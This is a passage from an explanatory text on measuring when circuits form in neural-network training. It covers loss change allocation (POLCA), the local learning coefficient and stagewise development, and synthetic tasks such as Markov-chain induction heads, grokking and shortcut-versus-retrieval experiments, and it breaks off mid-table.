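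The link between these tokens and a circuit would be more convincing if their losses still dropped together when the circuit formed earlier or later. For example, larger batches make induction heads form in fewer steps, so the loss on tokens that depend on those heads should drop earlier by about the same number of steps. Tokens whose loss only happened to drop at the same time in the first run might shift by a different amount.

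Shortening the context can also help show which text the model uses to predict a token. Wang and colleagues measured how much context the model needed to recover 90 per cent of its full performance on each token, and found that tokens needing more context were learned later. If a token's improvement disappears when researchers cut off the text containing an earlier mention, the model must have been using something in that text. The improvement should remain if the shortened context still includes the mention.

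These checks can provide evidence of a shared cause, but none of them identifies a circuit. Chang and colleagues point out that a token's loss can also stay the same while the model changes how it predicts the token. Tokens learned at the same time may depend on quite different changes to the weights, so some researchers group tokens by the direction in weight space that lowers their loss.

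## Two measures that find changes the average loss hides

The tens digit in 347 + 285 = 632 is a polygenic token, one that takes several skills to predict. To get the 3, a model has to add 4 and 8 and also carry the 1 from 7 + 5. If the model learns to add columns first and to carry later, the loss on that digit falls in two stages. The digit shares the first stage with every other tens digit, and the second only with digits that receive a carry.

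Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to separate such stages. It divides the change in each token's loss among the directions in which the weights have moved. A second measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how the loss responds to small disturbances of the weights. This response can change even when the loss hardly does, and measuring it doesn't require looking at individual tokens.

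### Splitting a change in loss

POLCA extends loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *LCA*. A training step moves every weight a little, and if the step is small,

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss in weight i) × (movement of weight i).

Multiplying a weight's movement by the slope of the loss gives that weight's share of the change in loss. If a weight moves by 0.01 where the slope is −2, its share is −0.02 nats. If another moves by 0.01 where the slope is 0.5, its share is +0.005, and together they lower the loss by 0.015. Because slopes change during a step, Lan and colleagues averaged the slopes at its beginning, middle and end. They used finer intervals where necessary, until the shares added up to within 1 per cent of the total loss change over a run.

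In the image classifiers tested, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights were lowering the loss at a typical step, and most weights alternated between helping and hurting. Single weights are therefore a poor place to look for a mechanism. Small peaks of learning also often came at the same step in every layer, so the timing of an improvement doesn't show where in the network it happened.

Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced single weights with directions that combine many weights, and they followed each token separately:

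1. At a series of checkpoints, compute the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Remove any overlap with directions already on the list, then add it.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate the share of the token's loss change between two checkpoints as s·m + ½·c·m². Here m is how far the weights moved along the direction, and s and c are the slope and curvature of the token's loss along it.
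3. Add up these shares over training. The result is the token's projected loss, a curve of how much movement in that direction has lowered (or raised) the loss on that token.
4. Discard directions along which the average projected loss rises. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rises, then group the others by the shape of their curves. The clustering algorithm sets outliers aside.

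The term with c corrects for the high curvature in these directions, which makes the slope alone misleading. Suppose the loss along a direction is ½cx² and the weights move from x = 1 to the minimum at x = 0. Extrapolating from the starting slope gives a fall of c, but the loss falls by only c/2, and the second term adds the missing +c/2. Calculating the exact curvature for every token would require too much computation, so the researchers approximate it.

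Two tokens whose losses fall by 0.5 nats over the same thousand steps would look alike on a plot of plain losses. POLCA can distinguish them if the first direction accounts for 0.4 nats of one token's fall and the second accounts for 0.4 nats of the other's. POLCA also clusters tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups, one for each skill it needs.

But projected loss can change suddenly even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, and one weight rises while the other falls by the same amount. The prediction stays the same, yet the two weights receive equal and opposite shares of the loss change, and both curves could move abruptly. The shares add up to the whole loss change in the original method, but they may not here, because a few dozen directions can't cover every movement of several million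 weights.

### Finding the carry

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed the loss on 5,000 digits from 1,250 sums. They knew which digits received a carry, so they could measure each cluster's purity, meaning the share of its digits that received one. The table shows the purest cluster for each method. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened.

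| Curves used for clustering | Best purity for carrying | Clusters with a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.51 | 0% |
| Change in loss between checkpoints | 0.52 | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 0.79 | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 3% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.86 | 30% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.95 | 31% |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 36% |

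Clustering the plain losses largely recovered each digit's position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones), but not whether it received a carry. With random numbers, a tens or hundreds digit receives a carry about 47 per cent of the time, so a purity of 0.51 is barely better than chance. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carry digits, and it contained 74 per cent of the carry digits that the algorithm hadn't set aside.

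The comparison favours POLCA in one respect, because plain loss gives a single clustering, while POLCA gives one for each of up to 50 directions and takes the best cluster from any of them. Random directions had about as many chances and reached a purity of 0.90, so most of the gain comes from splitting up the loss rather than from the choice of direction. That choice matters much more for the late changes, because random directions found almost none of them.

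The researchers date a change by the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a curve that falls gradually has such a point, so the 36 per cent figure for late changes isn't a count of jumps. Taken literally, their formula picks the sharpest upward bend, which on a falling curve is where a drop ends, so some of the 36 per cent could be drops that were already under way at step 1,000. The low figure for random directions makes it unlikely that the definition alone produced the result.

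The filters removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits for each direction before clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the Hessian directions because they worked best on this task. The 0.97 is therefore closer to POLCA's best performance than to its likely performance on a new problem.

### Clusters in Wikipedia text

The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Nobody has a list of the skills this model learned, so the researchers had to interpret the clusters. Software tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. The researchers gave a cluster a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70 per cent of its examples. They then refined the labels by hand after looking at each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest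 its centre.

Of 30 directions, they dropped four along which the average projected loss rose. At least one cluster had a simple label in 22 of the remaining 26. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the projected loss moved the opposite way on similar phrases that don't rename anything, such as items in a list. Some projected losses changed suddenly while the ordinary losses on the same tokens fell smoothly. Clusters based on plain loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

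This is weaker evidence than the addition test, since the researchers admit the hand-refined labels are hard to verify. The 22 directions are also difficult to judge without knowing how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label. The filters removed an average of 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens per direction, so each cluster describes a selected part of the text.

The labels couldn't have identified induction either, because they cover only four neighbouring tokens. A cluster of names that had appeared earlier in the passage would be labelled as nouns. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads would start to form in this run at about step 6,100 of 14,000. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, which was very low here, so the actual step could be quite different. Still, it would be easy to add a label for repeated text and look for a cluster that changes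 when the heads form.

Using POLCA on much larger models would take a lot of resources, because it needs closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive Hessian eigenvectors. In the addition test, directions from shuffled checkpoints did nearly as well on late changes, and Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions could probably be chosen with less compute.

### The volume of nearby solutions

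The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different settings of the weights can give the same predictions. Weights are degenerate if some changes to them leave the loss unchanged. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to estimate how degenerate a large network's weights are.

Suppose the current weights are at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. This volume shrinks as ε does. The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast:

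λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit of very small ε.

Halving the permitted rise in loss thus multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). The table shows examples with two weights and a minimum at zero.

| Loss | Halving ε multiplies the volume by | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | 0.50 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 0.84 | 1/4 |

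A weight adds ½ to the coefficient if it affects the loss quadratically, ¼ if its effect begins only at the fourth power, and nothing if it is unused. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights in effective use, so researchers also treat it as a measure of the model's complexity. The first two rows have the same coefficient because multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley steeper without changing how the volume scales.

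Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so the estimator samples from them. It starts at the current weights w* and takes many small random steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a batch of text, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. In the long run, this visits weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²),

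where nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

If the weights are very degenerate, most disturbances barely raise the samples' loss above that of w*, so the estimate is low. A single weight with loss aw² shows why the estimate is correct. Without the pull, the samples have a variance of 1/(2nβa), so their average loss is 1/(2nβ) above the minimum. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the value of a.

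Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers of this kind, includes networks whose exact coefficient is known from a theorem. No such theorem exists for transformers, so their estimates can't be checked this way.

### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training. They placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve levelled off, an idea they took from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

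n · loss + λ · ln n.

Suppose one region has a loss of 3.00 and a coefficient of 50, and another has a loss of 2.99 and a coefficient of 100. With little data, the learner is in the first region because it is simpler. Beyond about 54,500 examples, the second region's slightly lower loss outweighs its extra complexity, and the learner moves there abruptly. The coefficient rises from 50 to 100 and then stays level until the next such move.

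Neural networks don't train this way, so the argument only motivates the method. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. To find the pauses, they plot the coefficient against training time on a logarithmic scale, smooth the curve and look for points where its slope is at or near zero. The stage boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the cutoff for a near-zero slope. Once those are fixed, a program can find the stages without any information about circuits.

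Their language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the same design as some of Olsson and colleagues' small models. After finding the stages, the researchers looked for changes in the model that coincided with them.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
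| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams and the use of position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change identified |

The model's predictions most resembled bigram statistics near the end of the first stage. During the second stage, its performance on common sequences of three and four tokens improved a lot. Erasing the model's information about token positions barely affected the loss in the first stage, but raised it from the second stage on.

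Two heads in the first layer began to attend strongly to the previous token in stage 3, and two induction heads followed in the second layer in stage 4. The in-context learning score fell at the same time. Between the start of stage 3 and the end of stage 4, the model also became better at predicting the later tokens of "Dursley" after the name's first appearance, as in the 2022 study of the loss bump. As written, the definition of the induction score refers to attention on the earlier copy of the current token, but an induction head should attend to the token after that copy. This may just be a slip, and the improvement on "Dursley" suggests that the model was copying.

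The circuit began to form before it was visible in any of these attention scores. In stage 2, the heads that would become induction heads were already starting to read from the same directions in the model's vectors that the future previous-token heads were writing to. A stage boundary therefore doesn't mark when a circuit starts to form.

The first two stages aren't evidence of any particular circuit, because Michaelov and colleagues found similar phases in networks without attention heads. They also found that simple word statistics explain at least half of the variance in a model's log-probabilities after the earliest steps of training. Statistics like these could account for the largest changes in the coefficient.

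### The stage with a falling coefficient

Stage 3 is the best example of a change that is visible in the coefficient but not in the average loss. The coefficient fell for the first time after two long rises, while the loss fell by only 0.18 nats, partly because the stage lasted only 2,000 steps. Per doubling of training time, the loss fell by 0.43 nats in stage 2, 0.47 in stage 3, 0.40 in stage 4 and 0.22 in stage 5. The slightly steeper fall in stage 3 might be a faint trace of the bump, but hardly anyone would notice it in a single curve.

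A falling coefficient means that the model became simpler by this measure while previous-token heads were forming. The usual accounts of stagewise learning instead describe models that get steadily more complex. Nobody knows why the coefficient fell, but Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

The fall is also small, less than 3 per cent of the overall rise of 58. With nβ set to about 21.7, it means that disturbing the weights raised the loss by 0.07 nats less at the end of the stage than at the start. The researchers used the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint to make such differences easier to see. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which used different starting weights and data orders. In three of those runs, the fifth stage split into smaller ones.

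Repeated runs rule out chance, but they can't rule out a bias in the estimator. The coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is not at one. Its weights are on a slope, so the samples can drift downhill, which makes the estimate too low. A stronger pull towards the starting point limits this drift, but it causes a distortion of its own. With the pull included, a weight with loss aw² contributes

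½ · 1 / (1 + γ/(2nβa))

instead of ½. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a weight with a = 2.3 contributes only ¼, the same as a weight whose effect begins at the fourth power. The estimate can therefore change because the curvature changed, even though the true coefficient ignores curvature.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain why the estimator gives sensible results away from a minimum, but they show that it captures more than ordinary measures of curvature do. In a second experiment, they trained a 50,000-parameter transformer on regression problems. The coefficient revealed four stage boundaries, and two standard Hessian statistics revealed only one of them.

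In two later stages of that experiment, the coefficient fell by 12.3 and then 44.1, while the model's squared error fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. Many weights in the normalization layers went to zero, so the model read its answer from a few dimensions. The model also became worse on unusually large inputs. The loss barely shows this large change, but the change looks more like a network discarding parts than forming a new circuit.

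### One head at a time

The coefficient of a whole model can't show which part changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore disturbed one attention head while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much a head mattered for that text.

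In the same kind of two-layer model, the curves of the individual heads started out alike and then separated. When the researchers clustered the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means, including previous-token heads and induction heads. Induction heads ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many common token sequences, which ended with high ones. This makes sense because a short general rule takes less information to specify than a long list.

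The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. To check this without using the coefficient, they removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for the head with the higher value on code involved more punctuation and special characters.

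The researchers also used the method to find a circuit nobody had described before. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. From about stage 3, the coefficients fell for several first-layer heads that had memorized token sequences and rose for similar heads in the second layer. The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were losing simple patterns they had learned and starting to pass information to the second layer.

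Their main test involved a second-layer head that helps predict closing brackets and quotation marks. Removing it sharply raised the loss on these tokens. They then disrupted only the signals this head received from the first-layer heads. For a quotation mark nested inside brackets, this started to raise the loss at about the time they had predicted. For simple brackets, the same disruption had little effect by the end of training, so the first-layer heads seem to matter mainly for the nested case.

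The change may also help explain the fall in stage 3, because heads that forget memorized sequences should become simpler, but Wang and colleagues don't show that it accounts for the fall. No one has settled what changes in stage 5 either, which takes up two thirds of training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same five stages, still lists the main developments in stage 5 as undetermined.

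### How the two compare as signs of a circuit

POLCA and the coefficient are both more sensitive than the average loss, but to different things. POLCA can find a change that affects only some tokens, if there are enough of them to form a cluster. In the Wikipedia test, a cluster needed at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, or 2.4 per cent. POLCA would miss a circuit that mattered to seven tokens in 10,000 unless the researchers collected more text of the right kind. Carrying was easy to find in this respect because it affects more than a third of the digits in the addition task.

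The coefficient doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens, and it also reflects changes inside the model that don't affect its predictions. But Hoogland and colleagues expect only large developments, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to stand out in a whole model's curve. Detecting a head that matters for one rare task would probably require the refined version. Even for the model with 3 million parameters, estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on a single GPU.

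Neither measure responds only to circuit formation. Projected losses can jump because the weights moved in ways that cancel out, and the coefficient can change because a model learns word statistics or discards unused parts. To find out how often each measure gives a false alarm, researchers would need training runs in which they know no circuit is forming. The one-layer models that served as a control for the original bump would be a natural choice.

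POLCA comes closer to identifying what the model has learned, because its clusters consist of tokens that people can read. It is less helpful for locating the mechanism, since each of its directions can involve weights from the whole network. The coefficient of a whole model shows only when a change happened. Its refined version also identifies the head and the kind of text involved, which is a good starting point for finding a circuit. With either method, researchers still have to remove or alter the suspected components to learn what they do. Wang and colleagues did this, but the POLCA experiments ended with labelled clusters.

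Predicting a circuit before it forms would be a more demanding test. A discussion of *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposed the induction bump as a test case for this kind of complexity measure. It also raised the question of whether the measure could predict new abilities that existing benchmarks don't cover. According to the discussion, one obstacle is that models expensive enough to develop such abilities usually have checkpoints too far apart. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

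## Synthetic tasks in which the mechanism is known

On synthetic tasks, researchers can calculate how well each likely strategy would do, then look inside the trained model to see which one it learned. They can also check whether a drop in the loss coincides with a change of strategy.

### The height of a plateau

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. Most experiments used two or three distinct symbols and sequences 100 symbols long.

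The simplest strategy, uniform, gives every symbol the same probability. The other two are the unigram and bigram strategies from the experiments of Varre and colleagues. The unigram strategy counts how often each symbol has appeared, and the bigram strategy counts how often each symbol has followed the current one. If the current symbol has appeared N times before, and symbol j followed it c of those times, the bigram strategy gives j a probability of (c + 1)/(N + k), where k is the number of different symbols.

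Suppose the symbols are 1 and 2, the current symbol is 2, and a 1 followed six of the eight earlier 2s. The bigram strategy gives 1 a probability of 7/10. If the sequence contains as many 1s as 2s, the unigram strategy gives 1 a probability of about 1/2.

With two symbols and a very long context, the average loss of each strategy follows from the way the chains are drawn.

| Strategy | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the best possible |
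|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.693 | 0.212 |
| Unigram | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Bigram | 0.481 | 0 |

Even the bigram strategy has a substantial loss, because the next symbol is partly random, so Edelman and colleagues plotted how far the model's loss exceeded that of the bigram strategy. This excess fell quickly at first, stayed near the level of the unigram strategy for a long time, then fell quickly again to nearly the best possible value. Ten runs with different random seeds had the same two drops, though not at exactly the same steps.

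The height of the plateau suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was counting single symbols. In the two-symbol case, a model that used the bigram strategy on 61 per cent of sequences and guessed uniformly on the rest would also have an average loss of 0.564. The researchers therefore compared the model's predictions with those of each strategy, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. On the plateau, the predictions were closest to the unigram strategy. Around the second drop, they moved away from it and towards the bigram strategy.

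The attention patterns are consistent with this. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This is the induction circuit, except that it spreads its attention over all the earlier matches, so its output reflects how often each symbol came next. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers did not noticeably improve on the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

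In this task, the second drop coincides with the circuit taking over. A small internal sign appeared shortly before the drop, when the first layer began to favour attending an odd number of positions back (one, three, five and so on). Only attending one position back is useful, but the researchers' analysis of a simplified model had predicted this preference for odd distances.

The same circuit can also form without a long plateau. When the researchers trained models on chains in which counting single symbols gave no advantage, the models learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The easier unigram strategy seems to have delayed the bigram one. A plateau can only be matched to a strategy if the candidate strategies have clearly different losses. With more symbols, there was still a plateau at a sequence length of 100, but the unigram and bigram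 losses were so close that the researchers had to double the length to make out a unigram phase.

### A drop that marks a clean-up

The Markov models were trained on new sequences throughout, so memorizing sequences would not have lowered their loss. With a small, fixed training set, a drop in loss can also come from memorization. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that sums start again from 0 after 112, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

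Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished model's algorithm from its weights and activations. The model treats numbers as angles on a circle, which turns addition into rotation. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where α_k is a weight and the sum runs over five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, just one short of a full set of turns. Frequencies 41 and 42 also score this answer highly, at 0.82 and 0.99, but 35 and 52 count against it, at −0.99 and −0.42. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets 1.4.

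This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the model's scores. Removing the key frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

Memorized answers have no reason to favour those five frequencies, so the researchers could use them to separate the two solutions. They defined two new losses:

- **Restricted loss** keeps the key frequencies and removes everything else. It is low when the general circuit works well by itself.
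- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It is low when the model can manage on memorized answers alone.

These move differently from the test loss, which is the ordinary loss on unseen pairs. The table follows the summary in course slides with the same title as the paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

| Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
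|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Falls | Stays high | High |
| Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Clean-up | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit is already growing in the second phase, but the test loss does not yet reflect it. The test loss drops suddenly in the third phase, as weight decay removes the memorized solution.

A clean-up can cause such a drop even if the general circuit doesn't change, because the model adds up the scores from both solutions. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the general circuit puts the correct answer 5 points ahead of some wrong answer, but the remaining memorization adds 8 points to the wrong answer. The wrong answer then leads by 3, and if these are the only two candidates, the loss is ln(1 + e³), or 3.05 nats. If weight decay shrinks the memorization's contribution to 1 point, the correct answer leads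 by 4, and the loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.02 nats. In the real model the circuit also kept improving, since the restricted loss continued to fall.

Dating the circuit by the drop in test loss would therefore place its formation too late. The restricted and excluded losses date it much more accurately, but the researchers could only define them after finding the key frequencies in the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of such progress measures. They are good for reconstructing how a known mechanism formed, but not much use for noticing an unknown one during training.

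### Learning while the training loss is flat

The training loss in that experiment was also a poor guide, because it fell early and stayed low while the general circuit grew. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found the same thing with the training loss clearly above zero, so the effect is not limited to cases where the loss has almost no room left to fall.

The researchers trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, and chose in advance to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout these steps, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to more than 90 per cent, and the share of the variation in the hidden layer that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 2 to 12 per cent.

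This is possible because accuracy and loss measure different things. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and each of the other 30 answers less than that, it is right, but its loss is 1.61 nats. When the average training loss is constant, the average log-probability of the correct training answers is constant too, but the hidden features and the predictions on other pairs can still change.

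The features also improved before the network used them well. At each stage, the researchers fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs and without changing the network. The new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

The unusual training method limits how far this result generalizes. Apart from weight decay, every update had the same length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving where the loss was flat. With the same kind of update, a one-block transformer's training loss rose as its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent. It isn't clear how often ordinary training produces such extreme behaviour.

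### Two heads and a smooth curve

Several circuits can also form one after another without any visible steps. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* by extending the labelling task that Reddy used. The model reads four labelled items and has to label a fifth. There are 64 kinds of item and three tasks, each of which assigns the labels differently. The fifth item isn't one of the examples, so the model can't copy its label. It has to infer from the examples which task applies and recall the item's label for that task.

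With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, each with a drop in loss:

1. At 30 to 40 per cent, the model looked only at the fifth item. With three possible tasks, it could do little better than guess among three labels.
2. At about 75 per cent, it also looked at the labels in the context, but not at which items they belonged to.
3. At 100 per cent, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used the combined pairs.

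The second step looks strange, since a label seems useless without its item. The researchers explain it with a simpler version that has two tasks and a different label for every item. The fifth item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it already belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. With K kinds of item, the chance of this is 4/(K − 1). The model otherwise has to guess between the two, so its expected accuracy is

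½ + 2/(K − 1).

The predicted values are 79 per cent for 8 kinds of item and 56 per cent for 32. Models restricted to this circuit came very close to them.

The formula also shows why a plateau can be hard to see. As K grows, the second level approaches 50 per cent, which is what the model gets from the fifth item alone. In the main three-task version, models with 128 or 256 kinds of item seemed to jump straight from the first phase to the third, and Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking gap between the two levels. A missing step in the curve is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped a circuit.

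With two heads per layer, the steps in the accuracy curve largely disappeared. One head came to attend only to the fifth item, while the other developed the circuit that uses the full context. Around training step 30,000, this second head passed through the intermediate pattern, attending to the labels in the first layer and to the fifth item in the second. The attention measures changed markedly then, but the accuracy curve had no corresponding step.

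The researchers suggest that circuits in large language models could change abruptly in the same way while the loss curve stays smooth. This experiment makes that more plausible, but attention measures don't show how much the intermediate pattern contributed to the model's accuracy. They can also exaggerate how sudden a change is, because a head uses an exponential function to turn its scores into shares of attention. If one position's score rises steadily, its share follows an S-shaped curve, so the jump in attention could have come from fairly gradual changes in the weights.

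### A shortcut with a known ceiling

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) is the most thorough test of a loss-based sign, with 75 training runs of a 26-million-parameter transformer. Its documents resemble logs of changing facts. Each statement gives a value to a slot, for example "box 12, colour, red", and takes up four tokens including a separator. A query at the end asks for the current value of one slot. The document gives that slot an old value several times and then a new value once, so the correct answer is the new value.

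The researchers varied the number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the number of statements between the update and the query. They ran each of the 25 resulting settings with three random seeds. Every document was new, so memorizing documents could not help.

The intended solution is retrieval, which means finding the right slot and reading its latest value. But a model can also ignore the query and copy whatever value stands at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This shortcut is possible because all statements have the same length, so an answer that comes d statements before the query is always 4d + 6 tokens from the end. If d is equally likely to take any of n values, the shortcut works at most 1/n of the time, or 33.3 per cent for three possible distances and 5.9 per cent for 17.

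Two runs with three possible distances stalled at 32.55 and 32.53 per cent accuracy, almost exactly the ceiling. The match was looser with more distances. Two other runs reached 70 and 73 per cent of their ceilings, and a third reached only 0.2 per cent accuracy because it had learned neither the shortcut nor retrieval. Four of these five runs were outside the main 75. Those four had only two copies of the old value, and retrieval formed slowly enough for the plateau to be measured.

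Liao and Liang used a separate test to confirm that the models on the plateau weren't retrieving. They checked how well the models predicted values elsewhere in the document that repeated an earlier value of the same slot. Copying from a fixed distance before the end doesn't help predict these values. The models scored between 0.1 and 4.6 per cent on the plateau, and they counted retrieval as formed once the score passed 95 per cent.

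The loss has a limit similar to this accuracy ceiling. A purely positional strategy does best by dividing its probability equally among the n candidate positions, which gives a loss of ln n on the answer, or 1.10 nats for three distances. The answer is only one token in about 200, so removing that loss would lower the document's average by about 0.005 nats. But retrieval also helps predict every repeated value earlier in the document, which makes it much easier to see in the average.

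### Dating the circuit from the slope

The researchers tested for retrieval only every 1,000 steps, but they recorded the training loss every 100. To estimate more precisely when the circuit formed, they plotted how steeply the loss fell against the logarithm of the training step. In all 50 runs with the first two seeds, this slope had exactly one peak before the end of training.

| Copies of the old value | Average step of the peak, first seed | Average step of the peak, second seed |
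|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 |
| 8 | 740 | 1,180 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 |

Retrieval formed earlier with more repetition, and the third seed gave a similar pattern. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that repeating the relevant input shortens a plateau. The number of copies may not be the only cause, because documents with more copies also had fewer different slots for the model to tell apart, about 9 instead of 28.

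The peak usually came a few hundred steps before the first evaluation at which the model passed the retrieval test, but the coarse spacing of the tests could account for most of that gap. If the peak is at step 7,500 and the model fails at 7,000 and passes at 8,000, the circuit may have formed exactly at the peak. In two runs the peak did come first, since it was at step 2,900 and the model still failed the test at 3,000. The safest reading is that the peak and the circuit come at about the same time.

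This peak in the slope is a far better sign of circuit formation than anything available for ordinary pretraining, since it appeared once in every run of the first two seeds. But in seven of the 75 runs, the slope was even higher near the end of training, because the loss fell as the learning rate dropped towards zero. In those runs, a program that looked only for the steepest point would have dated the circuit's formation thousands of steps too late.

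The logarithmic axis is partly responsible. The slope against the logarithm of the step is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number:

dL/d(ln t) = t · dL/dt.

The same fall in loss per step looks 40 times steeper at step 16,000 than at step 400. In all seven runs, retrieval had formed within the first few hundred steps, where its peak was small. This scaling probably also helps explain why later peaks were generally taller, from 1.6 at step 400 to 14.5 at step 9,600.

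Liao and Liang found another false sign while preparing the experiment. An early version of their software accidentally reused documents, and the model memorized them, which made the training loss fall as if the model had abruptly reorganized. They could tell because they knew the lowest loss possible without memorization, and the training loss had fallen below it. Nobody can calculate that limit for natural text, but a rising loss on held-out text would also be a sign of memorization.

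Even a true peak is weak evidence of what the model can do with its new circuit. In a run outside the 75, the slope peaked at step 10,100 and the model ended with a perfect score on the retrieval test, but it answered only 12.8 per cent of the final queries correctly.

### Two rules with the same loss

A model that has learned retrieval still has to choose between the values in a slot, and the loss can't distinguish between two rules for doing so. The new value is always the most recent one in the slot. It is also the rarest, because it appears once and the old value normally appears several times. If only one copy of the old value survives, the researchers count the later value as the rarest. "Take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" therefore give the same answer on every training document.

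To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents. They kept the first copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value. With red as the old value and blue as the new one, the slot changes like this:

| Document | Values in order | Most recent | Rarest |
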